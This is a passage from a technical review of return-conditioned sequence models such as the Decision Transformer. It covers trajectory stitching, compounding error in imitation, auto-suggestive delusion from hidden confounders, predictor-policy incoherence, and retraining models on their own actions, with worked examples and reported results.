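2. Find another recorded state close to that goal, possibly on a different trajectory.
3. Choose a state that came later on that second trajectory.
4. Train the network to take the original action when given the new goal.

In the five-state example, this turns "from 2, take this action to reach 3" into "from 2, take this action to reach 4". The change improved both models on five of six maze tasks and raised performance across ten environments by a factor of up to 2.5. In one task that used returns instead of goals, two recorded agents each collected one of two keys, worth 1 each, and the target return at test time was 2. The extra training pairs also helped on this task.

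The method needs a distance measure that reflects how far apart two states are in practice, because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close on a map but far apart on foot. The proof also covers only a single splice between trajectories and relies on assumptions about how smoothly behaviour varies between neighbouring states.

Other methods generate the connecting steps. *DiffStitch* (2024) uses a diffusion model to link a low-reward trajectory to a high-reward one. It estimates how many steps the link needs, generates the states in between, fills in actions and rewards, and discards poor links. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such methods, including the one by Ghugare and colleagues, usually suit only a single task or goals described by a few numbers. It proposes an explicit graph of connections for tasks with images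 and many goals.

### Three ways to add stitching to a Decision Transformer

The Q-learning Decision Transformer changes the return labels. Yamagata and colleagues first train CQL on the recordings to obtain a value estimate V for each state. They then work backwards through each trajectory, replacing the usual sum with

R_{t−1} = r_{t−1} + max(R_t, V(s_t))

In the small maze, a trajectory from the entrance to the dead end has a return-to-go of 0 at the junction. But V is 1 there, so the step from the entrance to the junction receives a label of 1. The wrong turn afterwards keeps its label of 0. An ordinary Decision Transformer trained on these labels can learn that walking to the junction can earn a return of 1.

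Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on D4RL mazes with a reward only at the goal. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning Decision Transformer | The same, with discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL discounts later rewards, so its estimates are often too low to replace the undiscounted labels. Discounting the labels too, as in the last column, brought the results close to CQL's or above them, although the large maze needed a different discount rate from the other two. CQL's errors also carry over into the new labels. On Walker2d medium-replay with all reward moved to the final step, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and the relabelled model scored 29.6, against 51.6 for the plain Decision Transformer.

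New labels do not solve the memory problem. In the small maze, the model still reaches the junction with a history that, in the recorded data, always preceded the wrong turn. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses this by varying how much history the model uses. At each step, it tries several history lengths, estimates the best return achievable after each, and keeps the length with the highest estimate. A model that came from the entrance can then drop that part of its history and act as if it had come from the side door.

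The estimate of the best return comes from a training loss that penalises an underestimate 99 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. This estimate approaches the highest return that the data support, because a few good examples influence it more than many poor ones.

Across six medium and medium-replay datasets for walking robots, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the original Decision Transformer, 45.5 for the Q-learning version and 66.7 for IQL. Most of the improvement over the original came from medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. Choosing the history length matters, since fixing it at 20 steps lowered the Hopper medium-replay score from 89.0 to 67.6. But on Walker2d medium-replay, the fixed-length version scored 64.5 against the original's 43.3, so much of that gain came from other changes, perhaps from how the model sets its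 own target return.

*Waypoint Transformer* (Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) breaks a distant goal into nearer ones. It trains a second network to predict the state K steps ahead from the current state and the final goal, and gives this predicted waypoint to the policy. For tasks with returns, the second network predicts the total and average reward still to come.

Conditioning on a nearer goal can help. Suppose the recorded agents in a corridor stand still 80% of the time and move forward 20% of the time, but all reach the end eventually. Conditioning on reaching the end adds no information, so a model imitates the agents and moves forward 20% of the time. If the model is instead conditioned on being one square ahead after two time steps, exactly one of those steps must be a move forward, so the model moves forward immediately with a probability of 50%.

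In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. Badrinath and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the recorded trajectories through either the start or the target region of the large maze extended into the other region. On one medium-sized AntMaze dataset, the Decision Transformer scored 0.0, the Waypoint Transformer 62.8 and IQL 71.2. RvS scored 58.1 when given the goal's location but no waypoints, so most of the Waypoint Transformer's improvement over the Decision Transformer probably came from being given the goal's location. Across the nine walking-robot datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 65.3, RvS 71.7, the Waypoint Transformer 76.8 and IQL 76.9.

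All three remedies add a learned prediction of what is achievable from a given state, which the original Decision Transformer lacks. Because D4RL's mazes contain many of the test routes, the maze scores may overstate how well any of these methods combines parts of trajectories that never occur together in the data. The experiment that removed the best trajectories is stronger evidence of this ability. With the top 40% or 50% removed, the Q-learning Decision Transformer beat the best remaining trajectory and came close to CQL.

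### Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

A robot that copies a skilled walker will eventually place a foot slightly wrong. The skilled walker rarely stumbled, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong too. This problem, called compounding error, affects all methods that learn by imitation.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's total cost can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, and each step can cost at most 1. Over an episode of H steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most about εH, and the learner can then incur the maximum cost on up to H steps. The total cost can therefore reach the order of εH². With ε = 0.001, this bound is 10 for 100 steps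 and 40 for 200 steps. If the learner could recover immediately from each mistake, the costs would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

For return-conditioned models, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a related limit on how far a trained network can fall short of the ideal policy given by the reweighting formula:

loss of return ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L)

L is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. C is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a state and how often the recorded agents did. α is the return coverage, which must now hold in every state, not only at the start. The effects of unfamiliar states, rare returns and long episodes therefore multiply. The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether the true rate is this slow.

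The classic remedy for compounding error is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add these corrected examples to the dataset and train again.

After a few rounds, the dataset contains the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, with the right response to each. The loss from mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to H, provided the expert can recover from a single error with little loss.

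Retraining a Decision Transformer on its own actions resembles DAgger in that the new data come from states the model reaches, but there is no expert to supply the right action. The data contain the model's own action and the true return from the environment. If a robot stumbles, steps the wrong way and falls, DAgger adds the step that would have kept it upright, whereas retraining on own actions adds only the information that the wrong step led to a low return. The model can learn a better response if it happens to try one, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will, so DAgger's guarantee does not carry over.

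More recent theory suggests that imitation may need less help than the quadratic bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the same cross-entropy that a Decision Transformer uses for discrete actions. With a deterministic expert and n recorded episodes, the loss of return is at most on the order of

R · log|Π| / n

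where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can represent. If each step pays up to 1, R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to H and not to its square. Ross and Bagnell took the error per step as fixed, but a longer episode also supplies more training examples, which lowers that error when the same policy serves every step.

The result requires a learner that can represent the expert exactly, and it is weaker when the expert acts randomly. Both conditions matter for a Decision Transformer, because the behaviour it imitates is usually a random mixture and only a few episodes may have the return the user requests.

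The problem is worse for continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and the physical system naturally damps out disturbances. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies that use only the current state, and does not hold if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's path. It therefore does not cover Decision Transformers, which also use earlier steps. But a low training loss on narrow, polished demonstrations is still poor evidence of how a robot will behave once it drifts away from them.

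## Why does the model treat its own actions as evidence about things it cannot see?

A sequence model can go wrong even after copying its training data perfectly, if the recorded agents knew something that the recordings leave out. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who hear the weather forecast and slow down when the road is icy. The recordings show how fast they drove but not what they heard. Fast driving in the recordings is good evidence of a dry road, because the drivers had heard the forecast. A model trained on the recordings hasn't heard it, so when the model happens to drive fast, its speed isn't evidence about the road. In a mistake called auto-suggestive delusion, the model still predicts whatever followed fast driving in the recordings, which is more fast driving.

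### A prize, a frog and an expert who knows

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. The recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both facts are correct, and nobody could predict the expert better without knowing what the expert knows. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box equally often. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the true chance is 1/2.

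Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box opened. The model *conditions* on its action, which means that it applies Bayes' rule to the action as if it had watched the expert take it:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and box 2, respectively. They apply to an expert who knew θ, which the model cannot observe. Here θ is a *confounder*, a hidden fact that influences both the action and its outcome. The two are correlated in the recordings because the expert used θ to choose a box, but this is no longer true when the model chooses.

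The correct calculation treats the action as an *intervention*, a choice made from outside the recorded process. The notation is do(a), and the *do-operator* deletes the expert's reasons for acting from the calculation. A choice made without knowing θ cannot depend on θ, so the probabilities for θ stay where they were:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

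Choosing between the two calculations requires knowing what causes what. If someone waited for the agent to pick a box and then put the prize in it, opening box 1 would determine where the prize is, and the answer of 1 would be right. The recordings would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which calculation applies.

### Why bad results may not correct the mistake

When the model makes only one choice, false certainty does no harm because the box is already open, but over many steps it affects what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time.

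Suppose the model pulls an arm at random and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the pull counts as evidence for that arm by 6 to 1 (0.6 against 0.1), while the missing payout counts against it by only 3 to 1 (0.75 against 0.25). After the failed pull, the model therefore considers that arm twice as likely to be the best, relative to each of the others, as it did before. The table shows what happens if the model keeps pulling the same arm and never wins.

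| Failed pulls in a row | Probability that this arm is best, conditioning | The same, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each calculation. With conditioning, one run found the best arm and two settled on a wrong one. In the worst run, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. With intervening, all three runs were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

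A longer episode does not always help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 pulls under a range of settings. In some settings, the learner that conditioned on its own actions recovered and matched the expert. In others, it repeated its first arm to the end and was right one time in five, no better than chance. A small change to the settings could switch the outcome. This makes sense because every pull adds both kinds of evidence, and over 2,000 pulls the kind that is stronger on average dominates almost completely.

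Conditioning failed over a wider range of settings when the expert made fewer mistakes. A reliable expert's actions are stronger evidence about the hidden fact, so the model draws stronger false conclusions when it treats its own actions as if they were the expert's.

Those two simulations applied the formulas directly. Vuorio and colleagues checked whether trained networks make the same mistake, using recurrent networks, which can remember past actions much as a Decision Transformer does. They generated new expert data for every update, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. On the five-armed machine, the network's choices closely matched the conditioning formula and were much worse than the expert's. The network also fell well short in three simulated control tasks, compared with an identical network that received the hidden fact:

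- a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped
- a HalfCheetah robot with a hidden target speed
- a four-legged robot with a hidden goal

Vuorio and colleagues added noise to these tasks, which made the expert's actions more informative than the environment's responses. Their results show that the delusion can occur in trained networks, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

The usual remedy for missing information is memory. A driver who cannot see ice, for example, can still notice the car sliding. But a Decision Transformer's memory of the last few steps also contains its own actions. Swamy and colleagues tested a cloned policy on versions of HalfCheetah and Ant with a hidden target speed, and it performed worse when given the last five steps instead of only the current state. They also cite a series of self-driving projects in which the learner kept repeating its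 last steering, braking or acceleration command. In the 2021 Atari tests, however, memory helped the Decision Transformer a great deal.

### How a target return can carry false information

A recorded return is evidence about the hidden facts because it partly results from them, whereas a target return is only a number the user chose. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on a chosen goal therefore causes the same delusion as conditioning on a chosen action.

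Suppose half of all days are icy. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −20 on ice, while driving slowly always earns 4. The recorded drivers know the forecast, so they drive fast on dry days and slowly on icy ones. The model doesn't see the forecast. If a user asks it for a return of 10, it acts as if the road is dry, because no recorded driver earned 10 on ice. It drives fast every day and averages −5. If the user asks for 4, it drives slowly and averages 4. No target return lets it match the recorded drivers' average of 7 without the forecast.

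If the recorded drivers had not known about the ice, a model asked for a return of 10 would still drive fast, but the ice would then be ordinary luck, as in the gambling environment. The return-to-go also appears in the prompt at every step, so the false information is present for every decision.

### When the problem disappears

After an action a and an outcome o, the two calculations give

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a)

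intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ,a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a|θ), the expert's probability of taking that action given the hidden fact. If the expert saw nothing that the model cannot see, this factor is the same for every θ and cancels out. The model can then safely condition on its own actions, although a target return can still mislead it about luck.

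The delusion also disappears if the observations reveal θ, because there is nothing left to infer. The observations don't have to reveal it perfectly. If the best arm of the slot machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failed pull would be 19-to-1 evidence that the arm was not the best. That outweighs the false evidence of 6 to 1, so the model would usually move on to another arm.

Swamy and colleagues note that standard simulated robot tasks show the learner the full state, which is why plain cloning can match the expert there. The same is true of the D4RL walking robots, whose recorded policies acted on the same joint angles and speeds that the Decision Transformer receives. A good score on those tasks is therefore no evidence that a model would avoid the delusion elsewhere. (Datasets that mix several policies do hide which one was acting, and this is the source of predictor-policy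 incoherence.)

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model so that it treats its past actions as interventions. Each training episode works as follows:

1. Draw the hidden fact at random and show it to an expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model assign a probability to each action the expert might take, then draw the model's own action from those probabilities.
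3. Ask the expert which action it would take at this point. The loss is the cross-entropy for that action.
4. Discard the expert's answer, carry out the model's action, and continue from whatever happens.

The training signal is *counterfactual* because it concerns an action that nobody takes. If the model also learns to predict observations, it trains on what the environment returned, which is a *factual* signal.

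In these episodes, the model chose its earlier actions without knowing the hidden fact, so those actions alone are not evidence about it. To predict the expert's answers well, the model must rely on how the environment responded. Suppose the box game allowed a second try. If the model opened box 1 and found the frog, the expert would then name box 2, and the model would learn to switch. The original recordings contain no such example, because the expert never found a frog. Ortega and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network, trained to the lowest possible loss, learns exactly the probabilities that the intervening calculation gives.

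The procedure is close to DAgger, which also asks an expert about situations the learner has reached. DAgger was designed to correct imperfect copying, and for that problem its advantage shrinks as the copy improves. But auto-suggestive delusion remains however good the copy is, so the expert's answers are still needed. In the three control tasks of Vuorio and colleagues, DAgger quickly approached the performance of the network that received the hidden fact.

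Swamy and colleagues also proved a general difference between the two kinds of training. When an expert corrects the learner in its own episodes, the learner's average shortfall per step in a very long episode depends on how well it eventually matches the expert and how hard a mistake is to undo. Their bound for offline cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that a learner without the hidden fact can hardly avoid. They showed that for some problems the offline bound cannot be improved.

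Counterfactual teaching needs an environment to act in and an expert who knows the hidden fact and can answer throughout training. Recordings cannot replace these. Suppose the expert in a recording opened box 1, but the model picks box 2. The recording does not show what would have happened next. The training program could switch to a recording that starts with box 2, but the prize was in box 2 in all of those, so the model would again learn that it always wins. Even a dataset that contained every possible sequence of events would not fix this.

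Vuorio and colleagues developed a method that needs access to the environment but not the expert's answers. They run the model in the environment and train a second network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. Because the acting policy has no access to the hidden fact, its actions add no false evidence about it. They then use the second network to label the expert's recordings with the inferred fact, and train the policy to imitate the expert given that label. This matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third. They also proved that recordings alone can be enough if the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each recording and every recording covers every state and action infinitely often, but few real datasets come close to meeting these conditions.

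Even with the correct calculation, the model acts as an informed expert would, averaged over the possible hidden facts. An expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to peek into a box first, so a model that learns from the expert does not learn to peek either. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy may not discover the hidden fact as fast as possible.

### A formal measure

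Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, define the delusion as

λ(p) = D_KL( p(a|s) ‖ p(a) )

Here s is the hidden state, p(a|s) is the probability of an action given that state, and p(a) is the probability that a model assigns to the action without seeing the state. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 if the two are identical. In the box game, the expert opens the right box with probability 1 and the model assigns that action probability 1/2, so λ = log(1 / (1/2)) = log 2, or about 0.69.

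The quantity λ measures how strongly the actions in the data depend on the hidden state. This dependence causes the delusion, but λ does not measure how wrong the model's predictions are. On the slot machine, for example, λ is the same whether or not the payouts are informative, although informative payouts can keep the model from getting stuck. Douglas and colleagues instead compared the model's predicted chance of success with the true chance in their own experiment, in which a small transformer tries to open a padlock.

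They also argue that retraining the model on its own actions removes the delusion without any expert. When the model picks boxes itself, half of its attempts end with a frog, so a model trained on those records learns that the chance of a prize is 1/2.

### Evidence from language models

Writers usually know things that their text does not state, so a language model could make the same mistake. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from text that includes its guess. In human writing, a confidently stated name is usually correct, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on large amounts of its own text would only confirm such errors. Unlike a record of opening a box and finding a frog, a record of the model's guess contains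 no correction.

Few studies test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which gave Google's Gemma 2 models a written record of pulls on a ten-armed slot machine and asked for the next pull. The paper varied how often the record repeated one action. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time.

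Schmied and colleagues suspect that the model's habit of choosing the most frequent action in the record comes from learning by imitation. After further training with rewards from the slot machines, the small model did this 35% of the time, down from 70%, when the record contained few repetitions, but the rate stayed high when there were many. This resembles the delusion, but simple copying would produce the same behavior. The researchers generated the records themselves using random choices, and did not test whether the model was inferring a hidden fact from them.

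In *on-policy self-distillation*, a more recent method, a language model attempts a problem and a copy of it that has been given the solution scores the attempt word by word. As in counterfactual teaching, an informed teacher judges the learner's own attempts, but here the teacher's extra information can harm the learner. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the results for mathematics. Because the copy already has the answer, it gives low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the points where a model reconsiders. The learner then stops reconsidering too, although it does not have the answer. In one set of experiments covered by the review, this training lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17%.

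Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, warn that this kind of training may make models give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. As in auto-suggestive delusion, the problem starts with a teacher who knew more than the learner, but here the learner copies the teacher's certainty instead of misreading its own actions. Robert and Qader conclude, partly from earlier work in robotics, that a teacher's extra information is safe only if the learner can work it out from what it will see once deployed. For example, a self-driving car's teacher may read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, because the car can work them out from camera images.

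## Why does the model act as if its own later moves will be poor?

In auto-suggestive delusion, the model draws false conclusions from its past actions. It can also misjudge its future ones. A return-conditioned model rates a move by how often the recorded players went on to succeed after making it. But the model will make the next moves, and it may play them much better than the recorded players did. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*, because the model predicts later moves from one policy and then follows another.

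### A safe move and a risky one

Suppose a game starts with a choice between two moves. The safe move ends the game at once, with a 60% chance of winning. After the risky move, the same player must choose among ten more moves, one of which always wins while the other nine always lose. The recorded players chose at random both times, so in 2,000 games they made each opening move about 1,000 times, winning about 600 games with the safe move and about 100 with the risky one.

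A model asked to win copies the proportions among those 700 wins:

P(safe | win) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 6/7

If the model makes the risky move, it then chooses a reply with the same request to win. Only one reply ever led to a win, so the model picks that reply every time. Overall, it wins 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 1, or about 66%, of its games. The recorded players won 35% of theirs, but the model could win every game by always taking the risk. More data would not help, because the recorded players really did win only 10% of the time after the risky move.

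The original example from Douglas and colleagues is a card game with three rounds, in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, so a model trained on their games and asked to win starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It wins two-thirds of its games, although it would win all of them if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in both remaining rounds.

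The problem gets worse as more good moves are needed in a row. If the risky route in the first game needed two correct replies, each chosen from ten options, random players would complete it 1% of the time. The model would then choose that route in fewer than 2% of games, even though it would still win every time it did.

### One step of improvement instead of a plan

The error comes from one factor in the reweighting formula, P(g|s,a), the chance that the requested return follows an action. For a game that ends in a win or a loss, this factor is an average over everything that happens afterwards:

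P(win|s,a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · Σ_{a′} β(a′|s′) · P(win|s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and β is the behaviour policy. After the risky move, β plays the winning reply with probability 1/10, while the model plays it with probability 1. A planner would work backwards from the end of the game and replace the average over replies with the best reply.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) distinguishes actions that lead to success if the recorded policy makes the later choices from actions that do so if the model makes them. Conditioning identifies the first kind, but a user needs the second.

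A separate weakness is that the model reweights moves instead of choosing the best one. The table shows the win rate in the safe-or-risky game for each combination of estimate and rule.

| Rule for the first move | Estimate from the recorded players' replies (10%) | Estimate from the model's own replies (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each move in proportion to its estimated chance of winning | 66% | 85% |
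| Always choose the move with the higher estimate | 60% | 100% |

With the wrong estimate, choosing more decisively makes the result worse, because the model then always plays safe.

In reinforcement learning, *policy improvement* means shifting a policy towards actions that would do better if later behaviour stayed the same. Russo proved that success conditioning is exactly one conservative step of policy improvement. It achieves the largest gain possible within a limited distance of the recorded policy, where the gain is calculated as if later behaviour stayed the same. The recorded data determine this limit, and the measure of distance heavily penalises giving much probability to actions the recorded policy rarely takes.

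Russo also gives an exact formula for the gain from changing the choice at any one state. The relative improvement is C², where C is again the standard deviation of the success rates divided by their mean. For the first move in the game, C² is (0.25/0.35)², so the calculated chance of winning rises by 51%, from 35% to 53%. The actual chance is 66% because the same step also improves the replies. A planner would have used those better replies to choose the first move.

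### Measuring incoherence

Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of a policy π as

κ(π) = Σ_s D_KL( G(π)(a|s) ‖ π(a|s) ), where G(π)(a|s) = P_π(a | s, success)

G(π) is the policy that results from conditioning π on success, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. κ is 0 when conditioning does not change π. For the recorded players in the safe-or-risky game, κ is the sum of 0.28 for the first move and log 10 (about 2.30) for the reply.

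Defined this way, κ is a poor measure of the harm. It is only 0.02 for the conditioned model, which loses a third of its games. κ can also be positive when there are no later moves to misjudge. Russo describes a single choice between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises a random player's success rate from 50% to 50.005%, and conditioning again would change the policy a little more, so κ is above 0. But the only problem here is that reweighting changes the policy only slightly when the options are nearly equal.

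Karwowski and Douglas therefore compare the policy with the choices that its own success rates would recommend:

π^δ(a|s) ∝ P_π(success | s, a)^(1/δ)

The smaller δ is, the more strongly π^δ favours the best action. Incoherence is now the divergence of π from π^δ, averaged over the states that π visits and summed over the steps of the episode. The conditioned model succeeds 60% of the time after the safe move and 100% of the time after the risky one. With δ = 1, a coherent policy would therefore make the risky move 62.5% of the time, but the model makes it 14% of the time. The incoherence is 0.50, all of it from the first move. In the slot-machine example it is 0, as it should be.

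A coherent policy can still be suboptimal. The coherent policy for δ = 1 still plays safe 37.5% of the time and wins 85% of its games (upper right in the table).

### Why the result is usually caution, and when it is recklessness

If the criterion is success or failure and the model conditions on it perfectly, the model can underrate its later moves but never overrate them. Russo's guarantee that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate holds from every state, not only for the episode as a whole. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extends this to individual actions and to tasks with rewards at every step, using an update that weights each action by the average return that follows it. After the update, the average return following each action is at least as high as before. An estimate based on the recorded players is therefore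 either right or too low, and it tends to be furthest off for moves whose success depends on skilful play later, so the model avoids those moves.

The model's caution leads it to take too much risk, so an aversion to chance does not explain it. In the card game, the model usually chooses a coin flip over a sequence it would play perfectly. In the safe-or-risky game, it favors the "safe" move, which loses 40% of the time, even though it would never lose after the "risky" one.

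The model can also overrate its later moves if it plays worse than the recorded players. Suppose the recorded players still chose the first move at random but always found the winning reply, while an imperfectly trained model finds it only 30% of the time. The recordings then show a 100% success rate after the risky move, so the model makes that move in 62.5% of games and wins about 41% overall. Always playing safe would have won 60%. The proofs do not rule this out, because they assume that the model copies the conditioned behaviour exactly. Even a perfectly trained model will overrate the risky move if the recorded players could see which reply would win and the model cannot.

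### How it differs from luck and failed stitching

Two changes to the game show how this failure differs from bad luck in a stochastic environment and from failed stitching. To illustrate bad luck, a ten-sided die with one winning face replaces the ten replies. To illustrate failed stitching, the ten replies remain, but the winning one appears only in recorded games that began at the later position.

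| Version of the game | How often the model plays safe | Model's win rate | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 66% | 100% |
| Die instead of replies | 86% | 53% | 60% |
| Winning reply missing from games that start at the beginning | 100% | 60% | 100% |

In the version with the die, the recorded first moves and results are the same as in the original game, so the model makes the same choice. But here its low estimate of the risky move is correct, because nobody can control a die.

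The contrast is clearer if a win after the risky move scores 2, a safe win scores 1, and the user asks for 2. In the original game, the model now always takes the risk and scores 2. With the die, it also always takes the risk but averages only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for playing safe. Conditioning on a high return makes the model act as if it could repeat lucky outcomes, whereas predictor-policy incoherence makes it act as if it will play worse later than it actually will.

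Stitching fails because of a gap in the data. In the version with the missing reply, no recorded win starts with the risky move, so the model never makes that move. In the original game, one recorded game in 20 contains the entire winning route, but the model still usually avoids it. Dynamic programming would solve both problems because it values the later position by its best reply.

But luck and incoherence overlap. Suppose the safe move also led to ten replies, six of which always won. The model would still play safe 6/7 of the time, but it would then choose a winning reply and win every game. Karwowski and Douglas proved that when transitions are deterministic, a conditioned model reproduces the successful recorded trajectories in their original proportions. If success also involves no chance, all of those trajectories succeed again, which agrees with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee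 for deterministic environments.

Incoherence therefore reduces wins only when the success criterion is the same for lucky and certain wins. ESPER's average-return labels would distinguish them here, with 0.6 for the safe move and 1 for the risky move followed by the winning reply. A user could then ask for an average return of 1 and get the best policy.

### How often it matters

The best evidence on how often it is misleading to judge actions by random later play comes from work on ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 deterministic environments based on Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. For each one, they calculated which action would be best at every step if all later actions were random. Always choosing that action was optimal in 104 environments,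 about two-thirds. PPO, a widely used online learning method, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) repeated the analysis with "sticky" actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The same rule achieved at least 95% of the optimal return in more than half of these environments. So averaging over poor later play is often harmless, but these figures don't directly apply to a Decision Transformer, because the rule always picks the action with the highest estimate and a Decision Transformer only reweights actions.

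In 140 small, randomly generated environments, Karwowski and Douglas measured how incoherent a policy conditioned on success was, and how often assuming random later play made a suboptimal action look best. The correlation was 0.40, so the two tend to occur together, but only loosely.

There is little direct evidence from Decision Transformers. Douglas and colleagues trained a small one on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and tested it against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. When asked to win, it scored 0.71 going first and 0.62 going second, compared with 0.57 and 0.33 without the request. A perfect player would never lose and would almost always beat a random opponent. Incoherence may explain only part of the gap, because the model also learned imperfectly and many wins in its training data depended on the opponent's blunders. Karwowski and Douglas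 suggest a cleaner test, which would control the training data for a game such as chess and compare the model's choices with exact answers to both of their questions.

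## Why should retraining on its own actions repair the model?

Auto-suggestive delusion and predictor-policy incoherence both arise because the recordings come from other agents, which knew things the model doesn't know or made later moves it wouldn't make. Douglas and colleagues therefore propose letting the model act in the environment, recording what happens, and continuing training on those records.

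### The argument step by step

1. Both errors would remain in a model that predicted its training data perfectly. A larger model or more recordings of the same agents therefore can't remove them.
2. The model's predictions concern what happened when the recorded agents acted. The user needs to know what will happen when the model acts.
3. When the model acts, it chooses without the hidden facts and makes all the later moves itself. Its own records therefore describe what the user needs to know.
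4. A model that fits these records correctly predicts the consequences of its own actions.
5. Asking this model for success changes its behaviour again, so it must act, record and train repeatedly.

One round of retraining can remove the delusion, because the model has no more access to the hidden fact in later rounds than in the first. Incoherence takes more rounds to remove, because whenever the model's play improves, its latest records come from a weaker version of the model.

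### What the model's own records contain

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. Douglas and colleagues compare how often an outcome follows an action in the two kinds of record:

expert's records: P(o|a) = Σ_θ P(o|θ,a) · P(θ) · P(a|θ)/P(a)

model's own records: P(o|a) = Σ_θ P(o|θ,a) · P(θ)

The extra factor, P(a|θ)/P(a), is how often the expert took the action given the hidden fact, divided by how often the expert took it overall. In the game with a prize in one box and a frog in the other, the factor is 2 for the box with the prize and 0 for the other, so the expert's records give a prize probability of 1 × 1/2 × 2 = 1. In the model's records the factor is 1, because nothing the model saw depended on θ, so the probability is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

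The model does not need to be given the prize's location, but that location must be drawn at random for each episode, independently of the model's choice. In longer episodes, the same formula holds, conditional on everything the model has observed so far.

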